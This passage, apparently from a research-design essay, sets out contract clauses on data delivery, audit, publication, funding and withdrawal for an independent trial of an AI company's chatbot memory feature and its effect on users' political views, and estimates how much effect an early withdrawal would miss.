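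5. Records. With participants' consent, the company sends the records the trial needs to a secure data room every week. An outside body runs the room. The agreement lists the details the company will remove, and it may not remove political content.
6. Audit. An auditor whom the researchers choose compares participants' own exports with the company's file, tests whether the memory settings worked and inspects the code that applied them. The auditor's report appears alongside the results.
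7. Publication. The researchers publish whatever they find. The company gets 30 days to point out factual errors, personal data and trade secrets, and a neutral lawyer settles disputes within two weeks. The company can publish a reply but can't delay the paper or announce the results first.
8. Funding. The company pays the full budget to an independent foundation before the trial starts. The researchers take no salary, shares or consulting work from the company during the trial or for two years afterwards.
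9. Withdrawal. The company can stop assigning memory with 30 days' notice and a public explanation, or immediately if participants are in danger. The researchers keep the records already in the data room, the money already paid and the right to publish. They survey everyone once more before the settings change, if it is safe to wait, and then debrief them.

Clause 9 matters most, because no contract can realistically force a company to keep running a version of a product it regrets. If the company withdrew, the trial would end, but weekly deliveries would let the researchers keep the data collected up to that point. The researchers should also state in their preregistration what they will analyze if this happens, such as the last survey that everyone received before the withdrawal.

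If a company withdrew early, how much of the effect the trial would miss depends on how long the effects of conversations last. By the end of week 16, the average participant would have had about nine political conversations, instead of 14 by week 24. If 69% of each conversation's effect survives until the next one, the effect measured at week 16 would be about 97% of the effect at week 24. If 98% survives, it would be only about two thirds.
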